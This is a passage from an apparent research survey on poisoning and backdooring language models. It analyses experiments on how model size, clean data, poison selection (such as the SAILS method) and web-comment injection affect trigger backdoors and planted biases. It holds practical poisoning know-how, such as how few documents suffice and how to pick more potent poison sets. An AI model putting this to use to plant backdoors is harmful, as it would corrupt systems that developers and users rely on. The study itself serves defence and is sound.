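None of these calculations compares small networks with large ones, because they all assume infinitely wide networks. Unlike ordinary deep networks, these networks also do not learn new features during training, because their kernel is fixed. For a network whose narrowest layer has width h, the output differs from the SVM's by at most a constant times ln h/√h, with a probability that approaches 1 as h grows. Leaving out the unknown constant, this bound is 0.22 at a width of 1,000 and still 0.014 at a width of a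 million. A certificate carries over to a finite network only if the worst-case output is further from zero than this difference, and neither team reports certificates for finite networks.

The exact method is also limited to very small training sets, because its computing time can grow exponentially with the number of labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that it is practical only for two-class tasks with 20 to 40 labels. The paper's own method handles graphs several orders of magnitude larger, and on a small citation task it certified more predictions than the exact method when 10% of labels were flipped. No method can certify more predictions than an exact one for the same model, so the two results must come from different classifiers.

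## Fine-tuning experiments across language model sizes

Developers release many language models in several sizes, so experiments can compare small models with large ones, a comparison that certificates for infinitely wide networks do not allow. Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small data set. This takes so little computation that one team can repeat it for dozens of models.

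The poison in these studies is mostly written by hand, generated by another language model or picked at random from a pool. Hardly any of it is optimized using gradients. The results therefore show how readily models learn from unoptimized poison, and an attacker who optimized the same number of examples might do much more damage.

### An early result with three sizes

The first finding on size came from Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned T5 language models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters to follow instructions. The attacker wanted the model to rate any text containing a chosen phrase as positive. The training data had about 500 examples from each of ten data sets on sentiment and toxicity, and the attacker placed 100 poisoned examples in five of them. The test used negative texts containing the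 phrase, taken from thirteen other data sets.

The smallest model rated about 40% of these texts as positive, and the two larger models rated nearly all of them as positive. The larger models also needed fewer passes through the data to reach the same error rate. Because both larger models were close to 100%, the experiment does not establish whether the 11-billion-parameter model was more vulnerable than the 3-billion-parameter one. A weaker version of the attack, in which every poisoned example had a correct label, succeeded in 25% of cases on the smallest model and 56% on the 3-billion-parameter model, both well below 100%.

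Wan and colleagues considered attacks that use second derivatives too expensive for models of this size, so they borrowed a gradient from a much simpler model. A linear classifier that counts words and short phrases gives each one a weight. For a text with a positive label, the derivative of its loss with respect to the trigger phrase's weight w_T is

∂L/∂w_T = −x_T / (1 + eˢ)

where x_T is the number of times the phrase occurs and s is the classifier's total score for the text. Training raises w_T most if the phrase occurs often and the text otherwise looks very negative. The attacker therefore searches existing texts for examples with both properties, using a language model to judge how negative they are. This did not always beat random choice. On the toxicity tasks, the selected examples succeeded in 71% of cases and random ones in 38%, but on the sentiment tasks random examples did better,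 with 84% against 69%.

A second experiment gave the opposite result for size. The attacker wanted the model to fail at any task, such as translating or summarising, whenever the phrase appeared. Scores fell by an average of 36.9 points for the smallest model and 25.0 for the largest. Repeated training runs could differ by more than this 11.9-point gap. When the attacker spread the poison over 18 tasks, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points between runs, although with 36 tasks it stayed between 42.9 and 46.0. The size comparison has no error bars, so it is hard to tell whether the largest model was more robust.

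### Twenty-four models in eight families

These mixed findings led Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) to run a much larger study, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from eight families: three generations of Llama (2, 3 and 3.1), two each of Qwen (1.5 and 2) and Gemma (1 and 2), and Yi 1.5. Every training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned, so the poisoned sets contained 25 to 100 harmful examples.

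There were three tasks:

- **Harmful requests.** The poison consisted of helpful answers to harmful requests, mixed with ordinary passages from books. The test measured how far the model would then help with other harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **Political bias.** The poison consisted of hostile answers to questions about one politician, again mixed with passages from books. The score ran from −1 to 1.
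- **Code backdoor.** The model learned to write insecure code if the prompt gave one year and safe code if it gave another. This score also ran from −1 to 1.

Only the third task is a backdoor attack. The first undoes the model's safety training, and the second could happen without any attacker if a company chose its news articles carelessly.

Bowen and colleagues calculated a learned score for each model by subtracting its score before fine-tuning from its score afterwards. They then regressed the learned score on the model's family, the poison rate and the logarithm of the number of parameters. Because the regression includes family, the estimate for size comes from comparing models within a family. The table shows the results after five passes through the data. A positive coefficient for size means that larger models learned more from the poison. The last two columns give a separate estimate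 for Gemma 2.

| Task | Coefficient for size | p-value | Coefficient for size, Gemma 2 | Probability that larger Gemma 2 models learn less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 | −0.063 | 96% |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 | −0.141 | over 99.9% |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.129 | −0.011 | 64% |

If the logarithm is natural, as is usual in such regressions, a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 0.15 higher on harmful requests, 0.09 higher on political bias and 0.06 higher on the code backdoor. These effects are moderate, especially the last two, which are measured on scales twice as long as the one for harmful requests.

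The effect of model size was statistically significant after every pass through the data for harmful requests, but only after the fourth and fifth passes for political bias. It was never significant for the code backdoor, where the lowest p-value was 0.056, after the second pass. The evidence that larger models learn more from poisoned data is therefore weakest for the code backdoor, the only task with a trigger.

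The backdoor results for OpenAI's models were no clearer. Most of the models did not learn the code backdoor, but GPT-4o mini, the smaller version of GPT-4o, learned it moderately at a 2% poison rate.

### The Gemma 2 exception

Larger versions of Gemma 2 learned less from the poison than smaller ones. One of the eight families must have the lowest slope, and singling it out after seeing the results exaggerates how unusual it is. Bowen and colleagues corrected for this by pulling each family's estimate towards the average of all the families, by an amount that depends on how noisy the estimate is. The table shows the corrected figures for Gemma 2. A second correction method gave similar results, so the reversed trend is unlikely to be due to chance for the first two tasks.

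The cause is unclear. It may be distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Or the small version may be unusually vulnerable, rather than the large ones being unusually robust. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 did learn more from the poison than other models of about its size.

When Bowen and colleagues left out Gemma 2, the effect of size became significant for every task and every number of passes, except for the code backdoor after the first pass. But removing the family that most contradicts a trend will always strengthen it. Excluding Gemma 2 makes sense only if one expects other developers not to repeat whatever made it different.

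The experiments also tested whether the effect of size disappears at lower poison rates, which would make it less worrying in practice. The effect did not depend consistently on the rate. After one pass through the data, it was weaker at low rates for two of the tasks, but after three or more passes it was stronger at low rates for political bias. The lowest rate tested was 0.5%, far higher than an attacker could expect to reach in data from the whole web.

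### Two further comparisons

The next generation of Gemma shows the usual trend. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, studied an attack in which the attacker instructs one language model, the teacher, to love a certain person, country or religion, and has it write short answers to ordinary questions. The attacker deletes every answer that refers to the target, then fine-tunes another model, the student, on the rest. The student often still picks up the preference, perhaps because harmless-looking wording carries associations that many language models share.

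To compare sizes, Draganov and colleagues repeated the attack for 30 public figures on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. For each figure, all three models trained on the same 10,000 examples with the same settings. They measured success by how much more often the student named the figure when asked about its favourites. More of the 30 attacks had an effect on the largest model than on the two smaller ones. The reversed trend in Gemma 2 is therefore not a general property of Gemma models, although this attack has little in common with the tasks on which Gemma 2 showed that trend.

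*PoisonBench* (2024), which compares six model families (Qwen 2.5, OLMo, Pythia, Yi 1.5, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2), has the most mixed results of these studies. Larger models were more vulnerable in Qwen 2.5 but more robust in Yi 1.5. Attack scores ranged from 0.67 to 81.34 across models, and also varied within a single model depending on what the attacker wanted it to mention. *PoisonBench* concludes only that a larger size does not by itself protect a model. This claim is weaker than the claim that size makes models more vulnerable, and it fits all of these studies better.

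### What else changes with size

A comparison across model sizes can mislead if something besides the number of parameters also changes. The learning rate is the clearest case. Lowering it to a tenth cut the success rate of Wan and colleagues' attack on the 3-billion-parameter model from 93% to 30%, while ordinary accuracy fell by 8%. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples to switch language after a trigger. At the highest learning rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, but the attack needed 90 poisoned examples at a sixteenth of that rate.

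Bowen and colleagues used the same learning rate for all 24 models. They used between 25 and 100 poisoned examples, the same range in which the learning rate determined the outcome for GPT-3.5-turbo. Because the best learning rate usually varies with model size, a single value can amount to stronger training for some models than for others, which could explain part of the size effect.

Their scoring may also favour large models. The harmfulness score is higher for answers that are specific and convincing, and the code score depends on the quality of the code. A large model that produces harmful answers or code just as often as a small one can still score higher because it writes them better. Subtracting the model's score from before fine-tuning does not solve this, because a refusal doesn't show how well the model could have answered. Bowen and colleagues included quality deliberately, since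 a capable model that helps with harmful requests is more dangerous. But the result measures both how much harm the poisoned model could do and how easily it learned from the poisoned data.

Another difference is that developers had trained all 24 models to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning may undo this training more easily in larger models. That would mostly affect the harmful requests task, where the size effect was clearest, and would be weak evidence about attacks that teach a model something new.

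Larger models also tend to learn any behaviour from fewer examples, so they may learn poisoned behaviour faster only because they learn everything faster. This makes no difference to an attacker, but to understand the cause, Bowen and colleagues suggest checking whether the size effect is larger for harmful than for harmless behaviour.

The 24 models came from eight families, an average of three sizes per family, and T5 and Gemma 3 also came in three sizes each. With so few sizes, one unusual model can determine a family's trend, as the smallest Gemma 2 may have done. Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned all 24 models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. They think that training all the weights would probably give similar results, but they did not test this.

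### Fine-tuning with more clean data

Large models usually train on more data too, so testing how well clean data protects a model requires holding its size fixed. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. They mixed the poisoned examples at random with 1,000 to 100,000 harmless instructions.

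The success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. A formula that fits the results is

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86ᵏ)

for k poisoned examples in a data set of size n. According to this formula, an attacker who faces 100,000 examples instead of 1,000 needs only three or four more poisoned ones, whatever the target success rate. Other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact form means little, but the weak dependence on n is clear from the measurements themselves. GPT-3.5-turbo behaved in the same way. For the language-switching backdoor, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the data set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

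These results agree with Manoj and Blum's theorem that the number of poisoned examples sufficient for a backdoor does not depend on the amount of clean data. The results do not show how model size affects vulnerability. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned data than Llama to comply with harmful requests, but OpenAI has not published how its fine-tuning service works, so the reason could be the training method, the learning rate or the model's size.

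Clean data weakened the backdoor much more when it came after the poisoned examples. When Llama was trained on all the poisoned examples first, further training on harmless instructions gradually removed the backdoor, and after 100,000 of them the attack's success rate was close to zero. Poisoned examples at the very end of training worked well when there were 100 or more but failed when there were 20. An attacker who cannot control the order will usually get a random mixture, which was also the most effective order for the attack.

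The experiment's design limits what it shows about clean data. For every poisoned example, Souly and colleagues added a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The training data therefore always contained as many direct contrasts to the poison as poisoned examples, and only the amount of unrelated, harmless data varied.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding contrasting examples can make a fixed set of poisoned examples far more effective. In their main experiment, a teacher model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing a trigger, a certain user name. The lists contained no German words. After training on these lists, the student model, Qwen3-8B, never answered in German, with or without the trigger.

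Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 clean number lists, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name. The student answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger, and never without it. Longer training does not explain the change, because a student trained on the poison alone for the same number of steps still gave no German answers. Training on twenty times as much poison without clean data produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

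With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the attack's success rate rose from 0% without poison to 59% when 30% of the examples were poisoned. It fell back to 0% when all of them were poisoned, so training only on poisoned examples would have made the poison look harmless.

The same thing happened in a small image classifier. The attacker added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7. The network also trained on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, and it classified only 9.8% of new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 when they carried the patch. Adding 9,000 normal images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%. The increase therefore came from the contrast between patched and normal images of the same digits, not from the amount of data.

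A ridge regression with two weights offers an explanation. One weight, w_task, belongs to the kind of task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the other, w_trig, to the trigger. Every poisoned example contains both features, so the learner can attribute the unusual behaviour to either. With n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean examples of the same task, the learner minimises

n_p (w_task + w_trig − 1)² + (n_c + a) w_task² + c w_trig²

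where a and c set the strength of the penalty on each weight. The task is a much more prominent feature than a single name, so a small change to its weight has a large effect, and a is much smaller than c. At the minimum, (n_c + a) w_task = c w_trig, which gives

w_trig = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, w_trig is 0.03, so the learner links the unusual behaviour almost entirely to the task, and the trigger has almost no effect in an ordinary conversation. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises w_trig to 0.76, because they show the task without the unusual behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation. As the amount of clean data grows without limit, w_trig approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), so the attacker still needs enough poison. In the experiment with 100,000 clean lists,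 Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones.

The regression does not explain some results. Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer in German without any clean data if it was trained on at least 50,000 poisoned lists. It did not learn this at all when plain gradient descent replaced the AdamW optimiser. The effect also depends on how similar the clean data is to the poison. Qwen3-8B again gave no German answers when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists.

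This helps reconcile results that seem to conflict. Souly and colleagues varied only unrelated data and supplied the contrast separately, so the amount of clean data hardly mattered. In *Phantom Transfer*, however, the poison rate was decisive: 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000. That experiment had no trigger, so clean answers to similar questions directly contradict the poison, and the model may learn something like an average of the two, as the toy learner in the first section does. If this is right, whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters to an attacker depends on what the model learns about the trigger from the clean data.

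### What random poison misses

All of these results depend on which examples the experimenters poisoned. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, measured this effect in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They kept the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed and changed only which examples from a pool the attacker poisoned. Across three backdoor tasks, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

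The backdoors made the model refuse harmless requests, output a destructive computer command or agree to harmful requests. In the smaller version of the experiment, the attacker chose two to five poisoned examples from 800 or 900 candidates and added them to 100 or 200 clean examples. The table compares methods for choosing the poisoned examples. Every method except the one in the first row could fine-tune and test the model 1,500 times and keep the best set it found.

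| Choice of poisoned examples | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average | 4% | 39% | 28% |
| Random, best set | 39% | 76% | 52% |
| Highest total influence, best set | 58% | 68% | 41% |
| Learned scores for whole sets, best set | 72% | 92% | 67% |

In the refusal task, one set of four poisoned examples makes the backdoor work most of the time. An experimenter who tried only a few random sets of four would have concluded that four poisoned examples are nearly harmless.

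The attack in the third row uses influence estimates, which are predictions, based on the model's gradients, of how much each example would contribute on its own. The attacker adds up these estimates and tries the sets with the highest totals. On two of the three tasks, this did worse than trying random sets.

The estimates for single examples can be wrong, as they often are for deep networks. But even perfect estimates would not be enough, because the effect of a set is not the sum of the effects of its members. Muhamed and colleagues write the success of a set S as

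R(S) = c + Σ a_i z_i + Σ b_ij z_i z_j + …

where z_i is 1 if example i is in the set and 0 otherwise, and the second sum runs over pairs. Adding up individual scores keeps only the terms a_i. If two examples teach the model much the same thing, b_ij is negative and the sum overstates their joint effect. If they complement each other, b_ij is positive and the sum understates it.

These interactions were strong in the refusal task. A search that added one example at a time, testing every candidate at each step, reached 0% success with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples that did best individually reached only 49% together, and four copies of the best one reached 0%. The best set covered astronomy, literature, linguistics and current events. Variety may help for the same reason that contrasting data does, which is that the model has fewer other features to associate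 with refusal when the poisoned examples share only the trigger.

Searching more candidates with a flawed influence score can weaken the attack. Muhamed and colleagues enlarged the pool from 900 to 50,000 candidates for SmolLM, a model with 360 million parameters. The influence scores of the selected sets rose, but their success rate fell from 36% to 16%. As the pool grows, the highest scores increasingly belong to sets whose effect the method overestimates.

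Their own method, SAILS, learns to score whole sets of training examples. It fine-tunes the victim model on several hundred random sets, then trains a small language model to predict the results from the text of the examples. The small model ranks about 500,000 new sets. SAILS tests the ten or so most promising ones on the victim, adds the results to the small model's training data and repeats. The method needs no gradients from the victim, so it also works on models that an attacker can reach only through a fine-tuning service. But it needs many training runs, which they estimate would cost an attacker roughly $75 to $150 in computing.

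The poison sets it found were less robust to additional clean data than the random poison in Souly and colleagues' experiments. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data, the attack's success rate fell to 0% if each training step used the whole data set. With small random batches, as in normal training, it still reached 71% in some runs.

Selection on this scale could change the comparison between model sizes. Bowen and colleagues drew the poison for every model from the same data sets and did not search for the examples that would harm each model most. Sets chosen for one model often lose some of their advantage on another. The sets that SAILS selected for Llama beat the best of ten random sets on six of nine other models for the refusal and compliance tasks, and on four of nine for the command task. If the poison Bowen and colleagues used was closer to the most harmful choice for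 large models than for small ones, their comparison exaggerates the effect of size.

The largest model in the study was Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion of them at a time. For the refusal task, the attacker had two poisoned examples among 200 clean ones. Random pairs succeeded in 16% of cases on average, while the best pair SAILS found succeeded in 72%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model also reached 72%, but with four poisoned examples among 200, and random sets of four averaged 4%. This is consistent with larger models needing less poison, but the two models come from different developers and Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned them differently.

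## Pretraining experiments across language model sizes

In a fine-tuning experiment, models of every size can train on the same data. In pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text from the web, larger models normally train on more text because they can make use of it. A common rule, Chinchilla scaling, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Under this rule, a model with 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion.

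This rule ties the poison rate to the size of the model. If an attacker places k poisoned documents of t tokens each in the training data of a model with N parameters, then

poison rate = k t / (20 N)

For a fixed number of poisoned documents, a model ten times larger has a tenth of the poison rate. An attacker using documents of 1,680 tokens would need about 7,000 of them to keep the rate at 0.1% for the 600-million-parameter model, and about 155,000 for the 13-billion-parameter one. Large models are therefore much harder to poison in practice if success depends on the rate, but not if it depends on the number of documents.

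Only Bouaziz and colleagues used gradients to craft the poison in the pretraining experiments covered here. The other experiments measured how models respond to poison that was not optimised against them.

### A fixed share of the data

The early experiments poisoned a fixed percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters and poisoned 0.1% of the data. They tried four attacks, which made the model produce gibberish, favour certain claims, comply with harmful requests or reveal its prompt. Three of the four still had a measurable effect after post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The effect of the gibberish attack, called denial of service, persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

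As Souly and colleagues point out, these models all trained on the same number of tokens, regardless of size. A fixed poisoning rate therefore also meant a fixed amount of poison, so the experiment could not show whether the rate or the amount mattered. The larger models also did not get the extra clean data they would normally receive.

### A fixed number of documents

In the gibberish experiment from the first section, Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents and let the clean data grow with the model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, scattering the poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of data. They ran each of the 24 configurations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

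Each poisoned document begins with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test the backdoor, the team had each model continue 300 held-out texts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so text with a perplexity of 50 is as hard to predict as a random choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The team counted an increase of more than 50 as a success because increases that large came with visibly degraded text.

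By this measure, 100 poisoned documents were too few at every size. With 250 or 500, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size, even though the poison rate was about 22 times lower for the largest model than for the smallest.

These results limit how strongly the required number of documents can depend on model size. The largest model has 22 times as many parameters as the smallest, but their thresholds differ by a factor of at most 2.5. If the required number is proportional to Nᵇ, where N is the number of parameters, b must lie between about −0.3 and 0.3. If attacks needed a fixed share of the data, b would be 1, which the experiment rules out for this backdoor. A modest trend in either direction is still possible.

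A constant threshold could mean that neither parameters nor clean data matter much, or that they have opposite effects that cancel out. The runs with half and double the data help to tell these apart. For a model of fixed size, four times as much clean data made little difference. The attack also worked about equally well on the 600-million-parameter model with double data and the 2-billion-parameter model with half data, which saw similar amounts of text (24 billion and 20 billion tokens). Over this range, neither factor seems to have a large effect of its own.

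The 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models were trained only on the standard amount of data, so the two effects could still cancel out at those sizes. Souly and colleagues suggest something similar. If clean data dilutes the poison even slightly, larger models must be somewhat easier to poison for the threshold to stay constant, which would agree with Bowen and colleagues' fine-tuning results.

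The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training at every model size. Because the poisoned documents were spread evenly, every model had been trained on about half of them by the halfway point, regardless of the amount of clean text. With 500 poisoned documents, the results of all the runs overlapped throughout training.

In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues tested whether earlier clean data protects a model. They took three saved versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and almost at the end. They trained each version at the same learning rate on entirely poisoned batches that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Each version learned the backdoor within four batches, although the last had seen four times as much clean text as the first.

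### What the constant number leaves open

Both backdoors are simple. One makes the model output gibberish and the other changes the language it writes in. Souly and colleagues chose them partly because their effects can be measured during pretraining. The effect of a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests cannot be measured then, because a model without safety training tends to continue harmful text anyway. Backdoors that produce more complex behaviour might need more poisoned data, and the amount might depend differently on model size.

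The backdoors also faded when training continued on clean data. After five batches of poison near the end of Pythia's pretraining, the attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so most of the drop came early. In other runs, the rate of decline depended on how the poison had been mixed with clean data, even though all the attacks had almost always succeeded at first. The team had too few runs to explain the differences.

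Post-training was a more serious obstacle, and Souly and colleagues report in an appendix that their pretraining attacks did not survive it. The constant number of documents therefore applies only to backdooring a freshly pretrained model, and an attacker who wants to affect the finished assistant may need far more.

### How ordinary performance declines with the poison rate

A backdoor can succeed without making the model worse at anything else. On eight standard benchmarks, a poisoned Pythia model's accuracy was within one percentage point of the clean model's. Measuring general damage requires higher poison rates.

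Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, at a range of poison rates. The poison was a trigger followed by either random characters or French text. For each poisoned model they trained a clean one with the same design, number of tokens and training schedule, and compared the two on clean text:

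Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

A Δ of 0.1 means the poison raised perplexity by 10%. The results roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poison rate. Under this law, doubling the poison rate doubles the damage if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, which is surprising because, by a standard argument, a should be 2.

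The argument resembles the derivation of the exact attack gradient, except that the attacker changes the amount of poison instead of moving a poison point. With a share ε of poison, the training loss is

L_ε(w) = (1 − ε) L_clean(w) + ε L_poison(w)

Suppose that both losses are smooth and that the clean loss has a minimum at w₀ with positive curvature in every direction. Differentiating the optimality condition with respect to ε shows that the trained weights move by approximately

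−ε H⁻¹ g

where H is the Hessian of the clean loss and g is the gradient of the poison loss, both at w₀. The weights therefore move in proportion to the poison rate. If w₀ also minimises the loss on clean test data, the slope of that loss is zero there, and a small move costs only a second-order amount:

increase in loss ≈ ½ ε² gᵀ H⁻¹ G H⁻¹ g

where G is the Hessian of the test loss. For small increases, Δ is nearly equal to the increase in loss, so it too is proportional to ε².

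The toy learner that computes an average gives the same result. If the clean numbers average 0 and the attacker's numbers are all 10, a poison rate of ε moves the average to 10ε. With the loss ½w², the damage is 50ε², which is 0.005 at a rate of 1% and 0.02 at 2%.

### Where fractional exponents could come from

Halder and colleagues prove that under these conditions the damage can contain only whole-number powers of ε, so a true fractional exponent must have another cause. They propose that the cause is rare, extreme data combined with a limit on how much that data can affect the learner.

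Suppose a learner estimates an average from data in which very large values are rare but important, and the chance of a value above u falls as u^(−q). To limit the influence of outliers, the learner clips every value at τ. Clipping loses information from the rare clean values, which causes an error proportional to τ^(−(q−1)). A poisoned value can still be as large as τ, so the poison adds an error proportional to ετ. A higher limit reduces the error from clipping but gives the poison more influence. The total is smallest when the two are of similar size, at a τ proportional to ε^(−1/q). Since the damage is proportional to the square of the error, it grows as

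ε^(2 − 2/q)

The exponent is 1 for q = 2 and 1.5 for q = 4, and it approaches 2 as extreme values become rarer. The fraction arises because the best limit changes with the amount of poison.

The exponent also depends on how much data there is per parameter. The formula above assumes that every parameter has plenty of examples, so the poison shifts each one slightly. Halder and colleagues also solve a regression in which the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples, so each parameter has only a few. A single poisoned example can then badly distort one parameter while leaving most of the others unaffected. Raising ε increases the number of damaged parameters instead of the damage to each, and the exponent becomes q/(q + 2). For q = 2 this is ½ instead of 1, so a small amount of poison does much more harm. Simulations matched both formulas. In this model, at least,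 adding parameters without adding data makes a learner more fragile at low poison rates, unless extreme values are very common (q below about 1.24).

The link to language models is more speculative. Gradient descent learns quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply and slowly where it is nearly flat. Finite training time therefore acts like a clipping limit, and longer training raises the limit. If enough directions are nearly flat, the same trade-off between clean signal and poison appears. Halder and colleagues found evidence of many nearly flat directions in one model with 168 million parameters, but they present the mechanism as a hypothesis.

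The measured exponents may also have a simpler explanation. When training stops before the minimum, the gradient of the test loss is usually not zero, so the damage has the form Aε + Bε². On a log-log plot, the slope of this curve rises gradually from 1 to 2 as ε increases, and equals 1.5 at ε = A/B. Over a limited range of poison rates, the curve can easily look like a power law with a fractional exponent. The theorem describes the limit as ε approaches zero, and a handful of training runs at fairly high poison rates cannot show what happens there.

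### When the larger model suffers more

At the end of the planned training, both C and a were higher for larger models. A higher C means more damage, but a higher exponent means less damage at low rates, because ε is below 1. The two curves cross where

C_small ε^(a_small) = C_large ε^(a_large)

which gives

ε* = (C_small / C_large)^(1 / (a_large − a_small))

Poisoning does more damage to the larger model at rates above ε* and to the smaller model at rates below it. Since C_large is greater than C_small, ε* is always below 100%. But C is the damage the fitted line predicts at a poison rate of 100%, far outside the range where the law could hold, and a steeper line naturally reaches a higher value there. A higher C alone is therefore weak evidence about damage at realistic rates.

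Which model is more vulnerable can depend on the poison rate, as an example with invented values shows. Suppose C is 2 for the small model and 4 for the large one, with exponents of 0.9 and 1.1. The curves cross at a poison rate of about 3%. At 10% poison, perplexity rises by 32% for the large model and 25% for the small one. At 0.1% poison, it rises by 0.2% for the large model and 0.4% for the small one. If the large model's exponent were 1.0 instead of 1.1, the curves would cross at about 0.1%, so an error of 0.1 in either exponent can move the crossing point by a factor of about 30.

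The trends in C and a imply that larger models are more vulnerable to heavy poisoning and less vulnerable to light poisoning. Their lower vulnerability to light poisoning fits the idea that spare capacity lets a model store the poison without changing its ordinary predictions. All the poison contained a trigger, so a model could in principle confine the damage to inputs with that trigger.

However, the models differed in training tokens per parameter as well as in size. The smallest model trained on about 64 tokens per parameter, the 774-million-parameter model on 21, and the largest on 31. The largest model's training budget, 39.9 billion tokens, is about twice what the formula used for the others would give. Halder and colleagues also found that C and a both change during training. They report that the exponent starts near 1, then falls in small models and rises in large ones. Part of the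 apparent effect of size could therefore come from training length.

### Opinions planted through web comments

An attacker who posts on many websites may control a share of the training data rather than a fixed number of documents, since a larger crawl collects more of the affected pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how large this share could be for public comments. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages in a large web crawl. When they simulated adding poisoned comments to stored copies of such pages, 72% of the comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13% of all crawled pages, about twice the share of documents that Wikipedia contributes to one large training set. The share of tokens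 would be lower, because each comment is short.

They then pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, with poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. The poison had no trigger and consisted of questions and answers that favoured one company over a competitor. For each of three pairs of companies, 40 short texts were used for poisoning and another 20 for testing. The score was the share of test cases in which the model assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%.

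The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the score. The last two columns cover models that received instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on clean examples of helpful and safe answers.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | 0.1% poison, after tuning | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
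| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Graf and colleagues describe the effect before tuning as roughly stable across sizes. This is true at 0.1%, where it seems to have reached a ceiling of about 20 points. At 0.01% the effect doubles from the smallest model to the largest, and at 0.001% it almost quadruples.

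But the larger models also trained on more poison. At a fixed poisoning rate and 40 tokens per parameter, the amount of poison grows in proportion to model size, so the largest model trained on 20 times as much as the smallest. The table allows some comparisons at nearly equal amounts. The 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens at a rate of 0.01%, and the 709-million-parameter model trained on about 280,000 at 0.001%. The effects were 9.5 and 11.1 points. For the models with 150 million and 1.3 billion parameters, at 500,000 to 600,000 poisoned tokens, the effects were 16.0 and 11.2 points. With ten times as much poison, the effect was slightly larger for the smaller model in each pair, by 1.0 and 1.4 points.

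Model size therefore makes no consistent difference when the amount of poison is similar, although the larger model in each pair had about ten times as much clean data. This result agrees with the pretraining experiments on backdoors, even though the poison here had no trigger. But both comparisons come from models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the experimenters repeated the same few texts many times to reach the higher rates.

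### Why less survives in larger models

Instruction tuning removed more of the poisoning effect from larger models. With 0.1% poison, 40% of the effect survived in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. The surviving share also fell with model size at the lower poisoning rates, from 58% to 18% at 0.01% and from 60% to 21% at 0.001%.

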